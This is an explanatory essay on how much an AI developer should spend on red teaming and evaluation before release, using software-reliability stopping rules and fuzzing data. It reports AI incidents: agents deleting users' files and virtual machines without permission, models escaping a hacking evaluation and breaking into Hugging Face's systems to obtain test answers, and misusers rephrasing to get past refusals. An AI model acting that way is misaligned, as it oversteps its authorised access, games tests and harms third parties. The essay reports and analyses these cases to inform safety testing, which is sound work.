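# How Much an AI Developer Should Spend Searching for Failures Before Release

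## What a developer buys when it tests before release

Before a company releases an AI model, it pays people and runs programs to look for ways in which the model goes wrong or lets somebody do harm. The company fixes some of what they find, then releases the model, delays it or keeps it back. A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, accepts any text as input, so testers can never try everything. Each extra day of testing costs money and tends to turn up less than the day before, so the developer has to decide when to stop. This is an economic problem, like a carmaker's decision about how many prototypes to crash, except that some of the people who later use an AI model will keep searching for failures for their own purposes.

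### Accidents and misuse

A failure is a behaviour of a model, or a way of misusing it, that its developer would want to fix or block before release. What counts as a failure therefore depends partly on what the developer wants. For example, a frank answer about drug doses may be a failure in a children's tutor but exactly what a tool for doctors is built to provide.

Some failures are accidents. OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models on 9 July 2026. The next day, the investor Matt Shumer had one of them, GPT-5.6 Sol, clean up his Mac. The model was working as an agent, meaning that it ran commands on the machine by itself instead of only writing text. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1671*, a helper agent got a directory name wrong and deleted most of the files in Shumer's home directory before he stopped it. Shumer had given the model full access to his computer, as eWeek's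 *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* reported, but he had not asked it to delete those files. Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI, quoted in Willison (2026), said that in most of a handful of such reports, the model had tried to make a temporary folder by redefining the setting that points to the home directory, and had then deleted the real home directory by mistake.

In cases of misuse, a user intends the harm. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes criminals, suspected affiliates of a group called ShinyHunters, who used the company's Claude models to break into businesses, copy their customers' data and demand money for not publishing it. The model did what its users asked, and the failure was that it helped. Developers try to prevent this with safeguards, such as training that teaches the model to refuse harmful requests and filters that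 read the conversation and block parts of it. These safeguards can fail when a user persists. In another of Anthropic's cases, a user linked to Chinese local security organs asked Claude for a report on suppressing dissent, and Claude refused. The user rephrased the request and got guidance that named ten private citizens as targets for police control.

Accidents and misuse require different tests. Accidents happen to ordinary users at some rate, which a tester can estimate by watching the model do ordinary work. A misuser who meets a refusal tries something else, so a low failure rate on ordinary requests is weak evidence that the model will resist misuse. To test for misuse, the tester has to keep trying new approaches after a refusal, as a misuser would.

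### Who does the looking

An evaluation is any planned test of a model. The simplest kind is a fixed set of prompts with a rule for scoring the replies, which a developer can run automatically on every new model. Red teaming is a search for failures by people or programs acting as an adversary would. According to Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), the term comes from military war games and reached AI through computer security. Unlike a fixed set of prompts, a red-teamer adjusts each attempt based on the model's previous reply.

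A second CSET article compares the exercise to a bank that hires a team to break into its own vault. If the bank fears burglars, it gives the team lockpicks. If it fears someone who could talk a clerk into opening the door, it gives the team personnel files. A team with lockpicks will probably not discover that the clerk can be persuaded. The choice of testers and tools therefore determines much of what a search can find, even before the search starts.

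OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety document released with those models, gives a fair picture of who now searches for failures. OpenAI's own staff ran evaluations and replayed past conversations with the new model to see how it would have answered. Four private red-teaming firms and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, attacked the safeguards, and the Institute also tested whether the model would sabotage safety research. Two independent evaluators, METR and Apollo Research, examined how far the model could work alone and whether it would deceive people. OpenAI also ran automated attackers for more than 700,000 hours of GPU time to look for universal jailbreaks, which are single techniques that get past a model's safeguards across a whole range of harmful requests.

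How much testers find in an hour depends on what they can see. OpenAI let the outside firms and the UK institute read the reasoning of the program that polices conversations and see immediately which attempts its filters had flagged. Real attackers get neither. Testers with this access can target the weak points directly, and may find a good deal more in a week than someone typing into the public product.

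### What the search is for

Most obviously, testing gives a developer a list of failures to repair. The automated attackers on GPT-5.6 found a universal jailbreak that worked on some of a set of hacking tasks. OpenAI strengthened the safeguards and retried the attack, which no longer worked on any of the tasks. Before launching the models, OpenAI also dealt with everything the four private firms reported.

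Searching for failures also helps the developer decide whether to release, delay or withhold a model. In August 2026 OpenAI was preparing a later model, Astra. After running its own evaluations, it concluded that it could not rule out "critical" hacking ability, the highest level on the company's scale. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the company then slowed the release, expanded its safety testing and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements. The evaluations changed the timing of the release and the precautions around it, even though there was no bug to fix.

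Finding a failure is useful only if someone repairs something or makes a different decision because of it. CSET writes of security testing in general that "red-teaming does not improve security, it only attempts to measure it." If a company will release its model on Friday whatever a test finds, testing on Thursday can help only if staff repair something overnight or users act on a warning.

OpenAI had seen a case similar to the deleted files before it released GPT-5.6 Sol. A user inside the company had told the model to delete three virtual machines (simulated computers that run on a shared server). The model could not find them, so it picked three others without asking and deleted working files there, possibly including unsaved work. OpenAI published the episode, called the rate of such behaviour low, advised users to supervise the model's coding work, and went ahead with the release. After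 the complaints in July, it rewrote its documentation to steer users towards safer settings, added safeguards and promised a post-mortem, as The Decoder reported.

Choosing the wrong machines without asking is a different mistake from mixing up a directory name, and a fix for the first might not have prevented the second, so it doesn't follow that OpenAI had found this very failure and ignored it. Still, it seems the company could have steered people away from the riskiest setting a week earlier. Until then, its search had mainly produced advice, which protects only the users who read and follow it.

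### What it costs

Developers spend their testing money on salaries, fees to outside firms, and sometimes expensive materials. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, described a client who wanted a harder test of hacking skill, in which models have to find serious software flaws that nobody has published. To build it responsibly, Canal said, EquiStamp would have to buy knowledge of such flaws on the open market for $50,000 to $100,000 each, bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments.

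Computing is a separate cost, because the chips that run automated attackers could otherwise train the next model or serve customers. Bigger and longer tests need more chips.

Delay cost is what a developer or its users lose for each day that release is put off. The developer mostly loses revenue and ground to competitors. Users lose whatever the model would have done for them, which sometimes includes protection. OpenAI argued that GPT-5.6 was better at finding and fixing security flaws than at exploiting them in real attacks, so early access would help defenders. OpenAI also profits from early access, which is a reason to treat the argument with some care, but not to dismiss it. *Beware delaying public deployment*, an essay which does not promote a product, argues that delay can also harm everyone, because the public has less chance to understand the technology and react to it if companies'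 internal models are far ahead of the released ones. The essay grants that a developer can keep some of the benefit by giving the model early to selected researchers, policymakers and businesses.

A developer can, to some extent, trade spending against delay. Ten testers working at the same time for a week cost about as much in wages as one tester working for ten weeks, but they delay the release far less. This doesn't work when one step has to wait for another, such as when testers need to attack a safeguard again after it is repaired.

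Testing can also do harm itself. In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well some of its models could hack, with their usual refusals turned down to show their full ability. The models got out of the closed test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to fetch the answers to the test (OpenAI, 2026). They reached some internal data and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Anthropic then reviewed the records of its own tests, and its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which a Claude model had entered the real systems of outside organisations. Unlike the other costs of testing, much of this harm falls on people who never agreed to the test. It can also disrupt the developer's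 own work, and OpenAI paused certain training for two weeks afterwards to make its systems more secure.

### Weighing one more day

Testing before release prevents harm and avoids more expensive repairs later. Before release, the developer is fixing a product that nobody depends on yet. After release, the developer also has to investigate complaints, get the fix to every user and answer for the damage, and no fix can restore a lost file that the user hadn't backed up.

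Expected harm is the probability of a loss multiplied by its size, so a 1 per cent chance of losing $20 million is an expected harm of $200,000. That is twice the total harm from a hundred small failures that are each certain to cost $1,000, so counting failures is a poor way to judge a search. The expected harm from failures still unfound or unrepaired when the search stops is the residual risk, and the developer, its users and everybody else remain exposed to it.

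A search for failures usually yields less as it goes on, because testers find the easy failures first. Economists call this diminishing returns. A team might find twelve new failures on Monday, six on Tuesday and three on Wednesday. The average is seven a day, but the marginal yield, meaning what the latest day added, is only three. A manager deciding whether to continue on Thursday should expect fewer than three new failures, rather than seven, and weigh the value of finding them against the cost of another day of testing.

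### Release comes in stages

Release has become a series of steps, and a developer can search for failures before each one, which complicates the decision about how much to search.

The first step is use inside the company. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) expected companies to use their most advanced future systems internally first, with large benefits and large risks. The next step is limited access. At the US government's request, OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners on 26 June 2026 (OpenAI, *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card*, 2026), and it opened the model to the public two weeks later. It released GPT-6 Astra the same way in September, starting with businesses so that they could fix their own weaknesses. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) compared this to Anthropic's restricted release of its Mythos model.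 Limited access partly continues the search for failures, since the first users run into failures that no tester thought of.

After giving the public access to a model, a developer can also publish its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, so that anyone can download and run it, though many developers never do. A company can switch off a model that runs on its own computers but not the copies on other people's, so any failure it misses before publishing the weights stays available for good. In July 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he was holding back a downloadable model for more safety tests because "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back" (quoted in The Hans India's *Sam Altman Confirms Indefinite Delay of OpenAI’s Open-Source Model Over Safety*).

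Marius Hobbhahn, who heads Apollo Research and is one of Stix's co-authors, thinks that the early steps matter and that testing should not wait until the public is about to get the model. "External deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm," he wrote after the Hugging Face break-in, in a post that Axios quoted. He argued that a capable model with aims its makers did not intend will already do harm during training or internal tests. The break-in supports his argument, because one of the models involved was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. A developer that tested only ahead of public release would have had no occasion to test it. OpenAI now requires models like Astra to pass an evaluation of their behaviour before its own staff may use them.

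Hobbhahn's point is weaker for misuse. An extortion gang can't use a model until it has access to it, so public release is still the step that matters for that kind of harm. A developer therefore has several occasions to search for failures, each guarding against a somewhat different mix of harms. How much money, computing and time should it spend on each search before it stops and lets the model proceed?

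## When further search stops paying

A developer should stop searching when one more day of search costs more than the harm it is likely to prevent. Around 1980, software engineers found a way to calculate how many days of search this rule justifies. The calculation requires a discovery curve, which plots the number of distinct failures found against search effort, and a price for each failure the search misses. Both are harder to get for an AI model than for ordinary software, but the calculation still shows which quantities matter and roughly how much.

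### From a curve to a stopping day

The usual starting point is a curve that Goel and Okumoto, two reliability researchers, published in 1979. Suppose that a product contains *a* failures altogether, and that each one still hidden has the same small chance *b* of turning up on any day of search. Testers then find new failures at a rate of *b* times the number left. *Optimal Release Time Decision from Fuzzy Mathematical Programming Perspective* (2015) sets this out as a differential equation, dm/dt = b(a − m), where m(t) is the expected number of failures found by day t. If testers start with nothing, the solution is

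m(t) = a(1 − e^(−bt))

The curve rises steeply and then flattens just below *a*. Its slope, ab·e^(−bt), is the marginal discovery rate, the number of new failures found per extra day of search.

In 1980 Okumoto and Goel attached costs to the curve. Awasthi and Chaudhary (2009), in *Non Homogeneous Poisson Process Model based Optimal Modular Software Testing*, give the formula for the total cost of releasing on day T:

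C(T) = c₁·m(T) + c₂·[m(L) − m(T)] + c·T

Here c₁ is the cost of repairing a failure before release, c₂ is the higher cost of a failure that appears afterwards, and L is the end of the product's life. The last term is the cost of search, where the daily rate c can include the cost of delay as well as wages and computing. For an AI model, c₂ has to include the harm the failure does as well as the repair.

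Write D for c₂ − c₁, the extra cost of a failure that escapes. One more day of search catches m′(T) failures that would otherwise have escaped, so it saves D·m′(T) and costs c. Search pays as long as the saving is larger, and it stops paying when the marginal discovery rate has fallen to c/D. Putting in the slope of the curve gives ab·e^(−bT) = c/D, and so

T* = (1/b) ln(abD/c)

If abD is below c, even the first day of search costs more than it saves, so the cheapest policy is to release immediately. Awasthi and Chaudhary also mention the opposite extreme, where failures after release cost so much relative to the product's usefulness that T* reaches the end of the product's life. In that case the developer shouldn't release it at all.

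The number of failures left on the stopping day is c/(bD), which doesn't depend on *a*. A sloppily built product therefore gets a longer search than a carefully built one, but both are released with the same number of failures. This is because the developer compares the value of the next find with the cost of the next day, and neither depends on how many failures it has already removed.

### A worked example

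These figures are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for a real model. Suppose a model has 100 failures, each undiscovered failure has a 5 per cent chance of being found on any day, an escaped failure costs an extra $500,000, and a day of search costs $200,000. Then abD/c is 12.5, and T* is about 50 days.

| Case | Extra cost of an escaped failure | Cost of a day | Days of search | Failures left | Spent on search |
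|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting figures | $500,000 | $200,000 | 50 | 8 | $10 million |
| Harm doubles | $1 million | $200,000 | 64 | 4 | $13 million |
| Delay is expensive | $500,000 | $2 million | 4 to 5 | 80 | $9 million |

On the first day testers find about five failures, worth $2.5 million to the developer. By day 50 they find one every two and a half days, which is worth as much as the search costs. If failures did twice as much harm, searching would stay worthwhile for only 14 more days, because the number of hidden failures halves every 14 days.

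The stopping day doesn't have to be exact. The 50-day plan costs about $14.1 million, counting both search and escaped failures, and a plan of 40 or 60 days costs less than $1 million more. But stopping 20 days early adds $2.9 million, compared with $1.5 million for stopping 20 days late. A developer who is unsure of the right day should therefore err towards searching longer, at least if the curve has roughly this shape.

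The cost of delay matters much more. If each day of delay costs $2 million, the developer spends nearly as much on search as before but searches for less than a tenth as long, and releases the model with 80 failures in it. The search is hardly worth doing, because it reduces the total cost from $50 million, which is what the escaped failures would cost with no search, to about $49 million.

A company can therefore justify a short search by claiming a high delay cost, so that claim needs checking. A model that will earn $730 million a year brings in $2 million a day, but a day's delay loses less than that because much of the revenue is only postponed. Having more users doesn't by itself justify a shorter search. A model with ten times as many users loses about ten times as much from a day's delay, but an escaped failure also reaches ten times as many people. If both c and D grow tenfold, the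 best number of days doesn't change.

*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) finds a similar trade-off in a game between an AI company, defenders who patch software and attackers who exploit it. The company chooses how long defenders can use a new model before attackers get access. The best head start balances the defenders' gains against the company's losses from delaying public release, so it shrinks as delay becomes more expensive. Releasing the model early to selected partners also lowers c in the formula above, because some customers already have it while testers keep searching. An early partner release can therefore make a longer search worthwhile.

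### When nobody knows how many failures there are

A manager can't look up *a*, the number of failures in the product. In 1988 Dalal and Mallows found a rule that does without it. The developer counts the failures found so far, k, and stops on the first day t when

k ≤ (c/(bD))·(e^(bt) − 1)

Testers have a 1 − e^(−bt) chance of finding any given failure by day t. If they have found k failures, the best guess for the number still hidden is k/(e^(bt) − 1), and they should expect to find *b* times that number the next day. The developer stops when the expected number of finds, multiplied by D, falls below c. This is the Okumoto–Goel condition with *a* replaced by an estimate based on k.

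In the worked example, the threshold on day 50 is about 90 failures, so a team that has found 90 can stop. If the model had 200 failures, the team would have found more than 180 by then. It would keep searching under the rule for another two weeks, until 8 were still unfound, whereas a fixed 50-day plan would have left 16.

Höhle (2016), in *When Should One Stop Testing Software?*, tried the rule on a simulated project with 1,250 bugs, where catching a bug before release saved only a fifth of the cost of a day's testing. The rule stopped the search on day 82, after 989 bugs had been found. The estimate of 261 remaining bugs was correct. Stopping with a fifth of the bugs unfound was the right decision because catching each one before release would have saved so little. The rule needs a value for *b*, which Höhle estimated from the record of finds. Dalal and Mallows also assumed that the number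 of bugs is fairly large.

In *Equation of a Fuzzing Curve*, Bobukh (2015), a Microsoft data scientist giving his own opinion, proposed a rule that needs neither *a* nor *b*. The rule is for fuzzing, which means feeding a program very many generated inputs and watching for crashes. He wrote that for security alone, fuzzing should never stop. On business grounds, a company should continue until finding and managing the next bug costs more than dealing with a vulnerability after release, multiplied by the chance that outsiders find or exploit it. For example, if an emergency response costs $1 million, the chance is 60 per cent and an internal repair costs $100,000, the company should spend up to $500,000 searching for the next bug.

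He also gave a practical version, in which the company works out that sum, searches until it has spent it, and restarts the count whenever it finds a serious bug. This is easy to follow but, taken literally, it stops too soon. In the worked example, the team would stop after two and a half days without a find. That is the average wait when 8 failures are left, but the team could also wait that long by chance when 20 are left, and it runs that risk again after every find. About half the time, it would stop with 20 or more failures still hidden. Averaging the cost over the last several finds would remove much of the effect of chance.

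These rules all apply to searches. A tester who wants to measure how often a model does something can instead stop once the estimate is precise enough. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes a program from the UK AI Security Institute that works this way. A suite of 200 tasks with 1,000 questions each, asked five times over, takes a million calls to the model, and many of them add almost nothing to what the tester already knows. The program stops the test once the range of plausible scores is narrower than a width the tester chooses, such as five percentage points. In nine trials of about 2,000 questions each, it could have skipped between 57 and 97 per cent of the questions, which would have changed the score by an average of 0.6 points out of 100.

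The savings could go toward more red teaming. But the tester chooses the width without weighing harm against cost, and a width that is fine for comparing models can be far too coarse for assessing misuse. An attacker whose method works once in a hundred independent tries has a 95 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 300. To allow for this, Pilditch's program becomes five times as cautious when the measured success rate drops below 1 per cent. None of the nine trials had a rate that low, so Pilditch tested that feature separately.

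### How the budget grows with harm

If the developer in the worked example decides that an escaped failure would do ten times as much harm as it had thought, it should search for 46 more days, which nearly doubles its budget. The increase is much less than tenfold because Goel and Okumoto's curve is exponential, and other reasonable curves give very different answers.

Let E be the number of days of search, so the budget is cE. The developer stops when the marginal discovery rate reaches c/D, whatever the shape of the discovery curve.

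If the yield decays exponentially, then ab·e^(−bE) = c/D, and E = (1/b) ln(abD/c) as before. The budget grows with the logarithm of harm.

If the number of finds grows with the logarithm of effort, the curve is m(E) = (1/θ) ln(1 + λθE), which Awasthi and Chaudhary credit to Musa and Okumoto. λ is the initial discovery rate and θ controls how fast it drops. Setting the slope, λ/(1 + λθE), equal to c/D gives a budget of cE = D/θ − c/(λθ). The second term doesn't depend on the harm D, so when D is large the budget grows roughly in proportion to it.

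If the number of undiscovered failures after effort E is A·E^(−k), another unit of effort finds about kA·E^(−k−1) failures. When each failure would do harm valued at D and each unit of effort costs c, further search is worth its cost until E reaches (kAD/c)^(1/(1+k)). The budget therefore grows as harm to the power 1/(1+k).

| Shape of the curve | Budget when harm grows 10 times | Budget when harm grows 100 times |
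|---|---|---|
| Exponential decay, as in the worked example | 1.9 times | 2.8 times |
| Undiscovered failures fall as E^(−2) | 2.2 times | 4.6 times |
| Undiscovered failures fall as E^(−1) | 3.2 times | 10 times |
| Undiscovered failures fall as E^(−1/2) | 4.6 times | 22 times |
| Finds grow with the logarithm of effort | 10 times | 100 times |

How quickly the discovery rate falls depends on how much the failures vary in difficulty. Goel and Okumoto assumed that every failure is equally easy to find, so the ones left on day 50 are no harder to find than the ones found on day 1, only fewer. Littlewood dropped this assumption and gave each fault its own chance of appearing, as *Littlewood's model in software reliability* (1995) explains. Testers then find the easy faults first and the remaining ones get harder to find, and the discovery rate falls more slowly than an exponential, with a long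 tail of rare finds. A developer who cares more about harm can still find many failures worth fixing in this tail, but each one takes far more work.

In *Exponential Order Statistic Models of Software Reliability Growth* (1985), a report for NASA, Miller showed that the curves in the table belong to one family. Each failure has its own rate of turning up, and a single shape parameter, which corresponds to k in the table, controls the spread of those rates. The curve becomes exponential when k is very large and logarithmic as k shrinks to zero. The family also includes negative values of k, for which the number of failures found grows as a power of effort and never levels off. The exponent 1/(1+k) still applies there, so at k = −1/2 the budget would grow with the square of harm.

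Brady, Anderson and Ball (1999), in *Murphy’s law, the fitness of evolving species*, argued that large software systems are close to the logarithmic case. Using mathematics from thermodynamics, they showed that when the individual rates are spread widely enough, the chance that the next test fails falls roughly as one over the number of tests already done. Making failures ten times rarer then takes ten times as much testing, and software that has to run for 10,000 hours between failures needs at least 10,000 hours of testing. Determining which row of the table applies requires measuring real discovery curves, for software and for AI models.

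Failures that testers rarely encounter are also rare for users. Suppose that over the product's life, users give it the equivalent of U days of testing. With a logarithmic curve, the escaped failures that users encounter then cost (D/θ) ln(1 + U/E). The budget still grows in proportion to harm if U is much larger than E, as for a popular chatbot, but only with the square root of harm if U is much smaller than E. This analysis applies only to accidents, because people who misuse the product search for failures on purpose.

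### Fitting the curve too early

A developer would like to know at the start which curve it is on so that it can set a budget, but early data often isn't enough to determine this. Miller pointed out that no finite amount of testing can sharply distinguish a product with a limited number of failures from one whose failures never run out, and that the wrong model may fit the data better than the right one.

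The best time to stop testing can depend heavily on which curve is fitted to the fault data. Rinsaka and Dohi (2005), in *Discrete Optimal Testing/Maintenance Policy in a Software Development Project*, fitted three curves to data from a real project in which testers found 351 faults in 41 weeks. With the same costs each time, the best length of testing was 115 weeks for a version of Goel and Okumoto's curve, 59 weeks for a negative binomial curve and 39 weeks for a Weibull curve. At week 41, testing had therefore run two weeks too long according to the Weibull curve, but was only a little over a third complete according to the Goel and Okumoto curve. The curves differed mainly in their estimates of how many faults remained, which were about 62 for the first, 13 for the second and one for the third.

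Bobukh held that only short and medium-term forecasts of fuzzing results are possible. A program might have one group of bugs that are easy to find and another, just as large, that are far harder. For a long time, fuzzing finds almost only the easy ones, and the curve of bugs found flattens as if the search were nearly over. No amount of fuzzing can rule out a further group that is harder still.

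A developer can decide when to stop without a forecast, using only c, D and the present discovery rate, which it can observe. It therefore makes sense to approve the search in instalments and compare the latest yield with c/D before paying for the next one. The shape of the curve matters when somebody has to fix the whole budget in advance.

A low discovery rate may also mean only that one search method is exhausted. Brady and his colleagues had seen a debugging team reach diminishing returns, after which the next tester found several important bugs quite quickly. Bobukh observed the same thing with fuzzers, and guessed that twelve different ones running for a month would find more good bugs than a single one running for a year. The formula's *a* and *b* therefore depend on both the product and the search method. Before stopping, a developer should compare c/D with the likely yield of a new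 team or tool, as well as with the recent yield of the current one.

### Unequal failures and imperfect repairs

So far, we have assumed that every failure does the same harm. The rule still works when severity varies, as long as severe failures are as easy to find as mild ones, because D can then be an average. The rule is less reliable when severe failures are harder to find.

Suppose that, of the 100 failures in the worked example, 98 would cost $100,000 each and two would cost $20 million each. The average is still about $500,000. Suppose also that each severe failure has only a 1 per cent chance of turning up on any day, against 5 per cent for each of the others. The discovery curve looks almost the same as before because most of the failures are mild, so a developer using the average stops on day 50. It estimates the remaining expected harm at $4 million, but the actual figure is $25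 million, nearly all of it from the two severe failures.

Searching for another 25 days would be a poor remedy, because it would cost $5 million and remove only about $6 million of expected harm. Specialists who could find severe failures as quickly as other failures are found would be worth about $21 million over the first 50 days. Dalal and Mallows extended their rule to several classes of bugs, and Brady and his colleagues note that their equations work for any one type, such as bugs that could kill somebody, provided that there are enough of them to count. But the worst failures are usually too few to fit a curve to them alone.

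*A Survey of Software Reliability Models* (2013) notes that Goel and Okumoto also assumed that repair is instantaneous and perfect. In practice some repairs don't work, and Höhle adds that fixing a bug often creates new ones. Some analysts allow for this by assuming that only 85 per cent of repairs succeed. In the worked example, testers would then find 92 failures by day 50, but about 14 of them would survive repair. If nobody checked, the product would be released with 22 failures instead of 8. Towards the end of a search, retesting repairs is therefore likely to be a better use of effort than looking for new failures. Retesting takes little effort when it is automated, and Brady and his colleagues thought that repeatable automated tests made perfect repair a reasonable approximation for professional software. It is harder to check whether a repair to an AI model still works when the prompt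 changes slightly.

### When the average hides a catastrophe

The formula minimises average cost, so a 1-in-10,000 chance of losing $10 billion counts the same as a certain loss of $1 million. But a company that could survive many $1 million losses might not survive losing $10 billion.

*Optimal Release Time Decision* offers one way round this by minimising cost subject to a reliability target. If m(T) is the number of failures found by release on day T, the chance of no failures in the next w days is e^(−[m(T+w) − m(T)]), assuming that users meet failures as fast as testers do. In the worked example, a developer that stops on day 50 has about a 0.2 per cent chance of a first month without failures. To raise that to 90 per cent, it would need to search for 132 days, at a cost of $26 million. That would be a waste of money for mild failures, but the developer can apply the target only to failures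 that could kill people, for which it is easier to defend than an average.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) questions whether the ordinary economics of product testing applies to the most advanced AI. In the usual models of research and development, it argues, safety testing is friction that can at worst delay the product or lose the investment. But in a race to build AI as capable as people, testing helps determine whether the result is valuable or ruins everybody.

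Putting a huge D into the formula is not a reliable way to deal with ruin, because once the possible harm is large enough, the answer depends almost entirely on the part of the curve that nobody has observed. With D at $1 trillion and everything else as before, T* is only 341 days, by which time the expected number of failures left is four in a million. This result isn't credible. It comes from extrapolating a curve that fits the first few weeks of search down to a few parts in a million, where the hard-to-find failures would be. With a logarithmic curve, the same change in D would multiply the budget by about two million, which in effect means never releasing the model.

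A developer can instead set a limit on risk first and consider cost afterwards. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) does this for the pace of AI development as a whole, keeping only the plans that meet both a ceiling on risk and a deadline. In its model, delay also has a drawback unrelated to revenue, because existing systems still endanger the world while a lab pauses to do safety research. Another month is therefore worthwhile only if it prevents more danger later than it adds during the pause. The danger added each month falls as the lab learns. If safety knowledge grows by 10 per cent a month, for example, a 12-month pause adds about as much danger as seven months at the initial rate.

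## What software fuzzing shows about falling returns

How fast a developer's budget should grow with harm depends on how quickly new discoveries become rarer, which has to be measured. The best measurements come from fuzzing, where a machine repeats the same search millions of times at a steady cost. They suggest that software is close to the logarithmic curve, on which each further find takes several times as much searching as the last. They also suggest that a discovery curve describes only one way of searching a product, and that another way can still find many failures when the first has almost stopped finding them.

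### How a fuzzer works

Fuzzing began by accident in 1989, according to Visual Studio Magazine (2007). A member of Barton Miller's team at the University of Wisconsin was working over a telephone line during a storm, and noise on the line scrambled the commands, which crashed many basic system programs. Miller's team then began deliberately feeding damaged data to programs.

Suppose a fuzzer is testing a program that opens pictures. It starts with a few valid picture files, picks one, and changes it at random, for example by flipping some bits or deleting a block. It gives the altered file to the program and watches for a crash or a memory error. Most modern fuzzers also record which parts of the code ran (Shirai, Nourry and colleagues, 2025, *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing*). If the altered file reached code that no earlier file had reached, the fuzzer keeps it and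 makes further changes to it, so the search gradually reaches deeper into the program. The fuzzer repeats this cycle, often more than 1,000 times a second.

This makes fuzzing unusually good for studying search effort. Researchers can count the inputs exactly, and testing the millionth takes about as much computation as testing the first. Human testers get tired, learn from each other and change their minds about what counts as a failure, but it is hard to dispute that a program crashed. Researchers can also repeat the whole search 20 times from the same starting point to see how much of the result was due to luck.

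### What another machine buys

In *Fuzzing*, Böhme and Falk (2020) ran two popular fuzzers, LibFuzzer and AFL, on almost 300 open-source programs, using more than four years of processor time. Most runs lasted six hours, and one program ran for 90 days. They simulated extra machines by dividing the recorded times, so a six-hour run could stand for eight machines working for 45 minutes.

Finding the same bugs twice as fast takes twice as many machines. With 512 machines, 166 runs that took nearly six hours to crash on one machine would crash in under a minute. This is nearly true by construction, since six hours divided by 512 is 42 seconds.

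Finding more bugs in the same time takes many more machines. Each doubling of the number of machines added about the same number of new bugs, so four equal gains would require 2, 4, 8 and then 16 times as many machines as at the start. In a set of 25 test programs with known vulnerabilities, a straight line relating vulnerabilities found to doublings of machines explained more than 97 per cent of the variation in the number found. Returns were even worse on some programs. On Wireshark, a tool for inspecting network traffic, 64 machines covered no more code in 45 minutes than eight did.

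Returns fall because some bugs are far easier to hit than others. Suppose a program has five bugs, each ten times rarer than the one before, and a machine tries a million inputs a day. The table gives the chance of finding each bug in one day.

| Chance that one input triggers the bug | 1 machine | 10 machines | 100 machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
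| 1 in 1 million | 63% | 100% | 100% |
| 1 in 10 million | 10% | 63% | 100% |
| 1 in 100 million | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| Expected number of bugs found | 2.7 | 3.7 | 4.6 |

Ten machines run the first machine's million inputs in two and a half hours, so they find the same bugs ten times as fast. But in a full day they find only one more bug than it does, because the extra inputs mostly hit the same easy bugs again. If each bug were half as likely as the one before, instead of a tenth as likely, every doubling of the machines would add about one bug. If all five bugs had a 1-in-a-million chance per input, ten machines would find all of them in a day, and the other 90 would find nothing more. Goel and Okumoto's exponential curve describes this last case.

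In the table, finding the fourth bug takes nine extra machine-days and finding the fifth takes about ninety. A developer who decides that an escaped bug is ten times as harmful as it had thought should therefore do about ten times as much searching. This case is the last row of the earlier budget table, where the budget grows in proportion to harm.

The evidence is stronger for how much code fuzzing reaches than for how many bugs it finds. LibFuzzer stops at the first crash, and Böhme and Falk timed the discovery of one known vulnerability in each of the 25 test programs, so their line for vulnerabilities describes a search spread over many programs. Within a single program, they mainly measured how much new code the fuzzer reached. They also assumed that every machine instantly shares its discoveries with all the others. In a small trial without sharing, 32 fuzzers that track code coverage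 did little better than 32 that choose inputs blindly, so real returns may fall faster than their results suggest.

To illustrate the law, Böhme and Falk imagined that Google had found nothing new in a month of fuzzing on 25,000 machines. Google then uses 100 times as many machines for a month, finds five critical bugs and fixes them. An attacker who ran the same fuzzer for a month on 250 million machines, 100 times as many as Google's enlarged fleet, would find at most five more bugs. An attacker with twice as many machines as Google would, according to Böhme and Falk, have a chance of about 15 per cent or less of finding even one.

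The 15 per cent looks too low. Five bugs for a hundredfold increase is about 0.75 bugs per doubling, which would give the attacker about an even chance of finding at least one. An attacker who starts from scratch on the repaired program should have a better chance, about 70 per cent if the law holds exactly, because the two searches together amount to three times Google's effort. A defender with half the attacker's machines is therefore less safe than the illustration suggests, though each further bug still takes the attacker much more computing.

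### Estimating what is left from what turned up once

A developer who wants to stop when the discovery rate gets low enough has to know the rate, but a fuzzer can run for a week without a crash. Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, borrowed a solution from ecology. Ecologists can't catch every insect in a forest, so they use the species they have caught to estimate how many they have missed. In one survey he describes in *Assurance in Software Testing* (2018), 102 researchers spent 66 person-years collecting 129,494 insects and other arthropods, belonging to 6,144 species, from less than half a hectare of rainforest.

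In Böhme's version, each input is a captured animal, and its species is the program's behavior on that input, such as the path taken through the code. A crash is one species among many, so a fuzzer keeps making discoveries even when nothing crashes, and the rate of those discoveries is evidence about what remains to be found.

The simplest estimate is named after I. J. Good and Alan Turing. If the fuzzer has tried n inputs, and f₁ species have turned up exactly once, the chance that the next input shows a new species is about

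f₁/n

We can see why by removing each of the n inputs in turn and checking whether its species appears among the other n − 1. The species is missing only if the removed input was its sole example, so f₁ of the n checks find a new species.

Suppose a fuzzer has tried 1,000 inputs and seen 40 different paths, 12 of them only once. The chance that the next input takes a new path is about 12/1,000, or 1.2 per cent. If none of the inputs crashed, this is also a rough upper limit on the chance that the next one crashes, since a first crash would count as a new path. The true chance of a crash is probably much lower, because most new paths are harmless.

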